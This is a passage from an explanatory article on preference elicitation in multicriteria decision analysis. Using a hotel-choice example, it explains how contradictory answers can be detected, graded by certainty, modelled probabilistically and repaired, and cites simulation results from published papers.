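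With an additive model, the analyst can also set an error budget and keep every model whose total error is within it, instead of only those with the smallest error. For the hotels, the smallest error is 0.6, and up to a budget of 0.8 every model gives the order P, R, Q, S, apart from ties. Just above 0.8, the order of every pair among P, Q and R becomes open, although S still comes last. A small change in the budget can therefore turn a complete ranking into a mostly open one, and the traveller's answers don't determine the right budget.

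### Grading statements by certainty

Adam and Destercke's possibilistic approach gives each statement a certainty α between 0 and 1. Weights that agree with the statement get a possibility of 1, and all others get 1 − α instead of being excluded. To combine several statements, the analyst takes the minimum or the product of the possibilities for each weight vector. The degree of inconsistency is

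K = 1 − the highest possibility of any weight vector.

Suppose the traveller is 0.9 certain of "P over Q" and 0.6 certain of "R over P". All weights that satisfy the first statement violate the second, so their possibility is 0.4. All other weights have a possibility of 0.1 when the two statements are combined by taking the minimum. The highest possibility is 0.4, so the inconsistency is 0.6, and the original triangle remains the most plausible set.

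The traveller can state the certainty of each answer, or the analyst can use one value for all the answers. In *Théorie des possibilités et modèles numériques linéaires pour l’inférence*, Gaudillier, Belahcène and colleagues (2025) interpret this certainty as the highest price someone would pay for a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true.

Uncertain answers weaken the guarantee. Suppose the traveller's only answer is "P over Q", with a certainty of 0.7. P's worst loss is 2.2 over the triangle and 4 over all weights, so its graded worst loss is the weighted average, 0.7 × 2.2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.74. While the answers stay consistent, the smallest graded worst loss never rises from one question to the next. After a contradiction, the real loss can exceed it.

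In return, the analyst may notice mistakes. Weights that an early answer made less plausible still influence the choice of questions, so a later answer can contradict the early one. Adam and Destercke tested this with 200 simulations, each with 30 options scored from 0 to 1 on four criteria. The simulated users gave a random answer 30% of the time, so about 15% of their answers were wrong. Each session ended at the first contradiction, after 15 questions, or when the computed worst loss reached zero.

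| Certainty given to every answer | Average real loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.032–0.055 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.030–0.058 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.063–0.100 |
| 1 (ordinary robust approach) | 0.105 | 0.082–0.127 |

A certainty of 0.7, which matched the users' actual reliability, cut the loss by more than half, and 0.5 did just as well, so the analyst doesn't need to know the error rate exactly. The advantage of 0.9 over full certainty is less clear, because the intervals overlap. Some of the gain may also come from stopping early, because the graded versions sometimes detected a contradiction by the third question, whereas the ordinary version never detects one and keeps collecting wrong answers.

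A later paper, *Uncertainty in preference modelling* (Destercke, 2026), repairs the contradictions instead of stopping. In 100 simulations with 20 graded answers each, keeping the most certain group of consistent answers gave an average loss of 0.046. Assuming only that a given number of the answers were right, without identifying them, gave 0.130, and a naive correction gave 0.233. If the analyst had known the best consistent group, the loss would have been 0.007, so most of the 0.046 comes from not knowing which answers to trust.

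### Reasoning despite a contradiction

The simplest way to draw conclusions from graded statements is to ignore every statement whose certainty is no higher than the degree of inconsistency. This takes polynomial time for linear models, but it discards some statements that play no part in the inconsistency. If the traveller adds "Q over S" with a certainty of 0.5, the analyst ignores it along with "R over P", although it contradicts neither of the remaining statements.

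Gaudillier and colleagues also study a more permissive rule that accepts any conclusion supported by some consistent group of statements. "P over Q" and "Q over S" then give "P over S" with a certainty of 0.5, the lower of the two statements' certainties. But different groups can support opposite conclusions. For example, "P over Q" has a certainty of 0.9, while "R over P" implies "Q over P" with a certainty of 0.6. The analyst can prefer the conclusion with the higher certainty, but it is no longer a necessary one. Deciding whether any suitable group exists is NP-complete.

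### Putting probabilities on errors

If the traveller gets each answer wrong with probability ε, the analyst uses Bayes' rule to multiply the probability of each weight vector by 1 − ε for every answer consistent with it and by ε for every answer that contradicts it. The analyst then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and all weight vectors start out equally likely. After the answers "P over Q" and "R over P", the weights that agree with only the first answer have a total probability of 62%, those that agree with only the second have 31%, and those that contradict both have 7%. P has the highest average value, 5.56, followed by Q with 5.51. The analyst always gets a complete ranking this way, but the guarantee applies only on average and depends on the initial probabilities.

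Adam and Destercke object that rescaling hides the contradiction, but the analyst can still find it by looking at the total before rescaling. Here the model gave this pair of answers a probability of 5.8%, compared with 25% if the traveller had tossed a coin for each answer. A probability so far below chance is a reason to question the model.

Escamocher and colleagues keep the models that contradict the fewest answers, which avoids the initial probabilities and long computing times that many Bayesian methods need. This was much more reliable than the current-solution strategy but took more questions.

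### Telling a slip from a poor model

The analyst can start by showing the decision maker the conflicting statements. Mousseau, Dias and Figueira describe two possible reactions. Someone who made a mistake will agree to change an example, whereas someone who stands by all the examples needs a different model. But people may also defend a mistake, or change an answer they believe in because the program flagged it, so their reaction is worth checking in other ways.

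One check is to repeat the question later with the hotels in a different order. A traveller who makes independent mistakes one time in ten will make the same mistake twice only one time in a hundred. A contradiction that remains after the repetition therefore suggests that the model does not fit, unless a misleading description caused the same error both times.

Other questions test a particular assumption. Consider two comparisons with the same price:

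- (8, 3, 5) or (6, 5, 5)
- (6, 5, 5) or (4, 7, 5)

Both choices exchange two comfort points for two commute points, so a weighted sum must favour comfort in both, favour commute in both, or give two ties. Modelling a traveller who chooses (6, 5, 5) both times therefore requires nonlinear value functions.

The analyst tests independence by repeating the first comparison with a price score of 9 for both hotels. If the preference reverses, no additive model fits, whatever the shape of its value functions. This could happen if the traveller cares more about comfort when the room is expensive.

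Ersek Uyanık suggests testing the noncompensatory sorting model by taking an unacceptable option and improving a score that is already good enough. If the traveller rejects Q but would accept it at a much lower price, the criteria compensate for each other. The reverse test, making a bad score worse, is less conclusive because a veto could also explain the change.

The pattern of the contradictions may also help distinguish wrong answers from a model that doesn't fit. Adam and Destercke (2022), in *Identifying and repairing inconsistencies in preference elicitation*, simulate someone who gives a weight of 0.7 to whichever of two criteria has the higher score. A weighted sum with fixed weights can't represent this, and the answers form two separate consistent groups of similar size, one for each criterion. In another example, with three right and three wrong answers, they found four overlapping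 groups and couldn't easily tell which answers were wrong. Each case is a single example, and finding all the groups is a hard problem when there are many answers.

### What a larger family costs

Once the evidence suggests that the model is at fault, the analyst can switch to a larger family of models. Destercke suggests preparing a series of families, each containing the previous one, and moving to the next whenever the current one fails. A larger family can leave more pairs undecided. In the hotel example, a family that allows any non-decreasing value functions fits both of the traveller's statements, but the only settled pairs are the two stated ones and "R over Q", which follows by transitivity. S could rank anywhere from first to last.

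Simulations in *Handling Inconsistent Preferences using Possibilities and Information Fusion* (Adam and Destercke, 2023) suggest that this drawback can cancel much of the benefit. The simulated users followed a model with interactions between criteria, while the program assumed few or none. The program detected a contradiction in 8% of cases after five answers, 30% after ten and 40% after 15. Adam and Destercke report that the undetected cases were those in which the user's preferences had no real interactions.

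They also measured the loss before and after correcting the model.

| Correct model | Loss with the wrong model, if detected | Loss after switching | Loss with the wrong model, if undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger family, with interactions | 0.095 | 0.068 | 0.009 |
| Different family with the same number of parameters | 0.103 | 0.006 | 0.024 |

Switching to a family of the same size removed nearly all the loss, but moving to the much larger one removed less than a third. With four criteria, the number of free parameters would rise from 3 to 14, and Adam and Destercke suspect that the answers were no longer enough to estimate them. An analyst who finds a misfit should therefore look for a different simple model before choosing a more general one, or expect to ask more questions. Undetected misfits did little harm on average (last column).

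### Letting the decision maker contest a step

A contradiction can also appear when the traveller disagrees with an explanation. Gaudillier, Belahcène and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-initiative scenarios for recommendations and explanations with defeasible inferences*, propose a dialogue that combines questions and explanations. When the traveller asks why the program recommends a hotel, it answers with a chain of smaller comparisons, shows how certain each one is, and asks about any that rest on a hypothesis. The traveller can then reject a particular comparison.

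In an example from Destercke's talk, a program recommends x over y with a certainty of only 0.3, and the user finds the recommendation implausible. The program shows the two statements behind it, with certainties of 0.8 and 0.3, and prompts the user to check whether one was wrong. The user replaces the less certain statement with its opposite, with a certainty of 0.6, and the program then recommends y.

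In the hotel example, the same dialogue could show whether the traveller made a mistake or the model does not fit. The explanation for P over R is that P is at least as good as a hotel scoring (6, 5, 5), which beats R on price. A traveller who prefers R would reject the first comparison. The analyst can then ask whether "P over Q" was a mistake. If the traveller stands by that answer, the problem is the inference from the full trade to half of it, which only a weighted sum justifies.

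The dialogue is still a proposal, and Gaudillier and colleagues list their next steps as formalising it, implementing it and evaluating its effect on recommendations. Destercke also raises the unsolved question of how the program should update its models when someone withdraws a statement.
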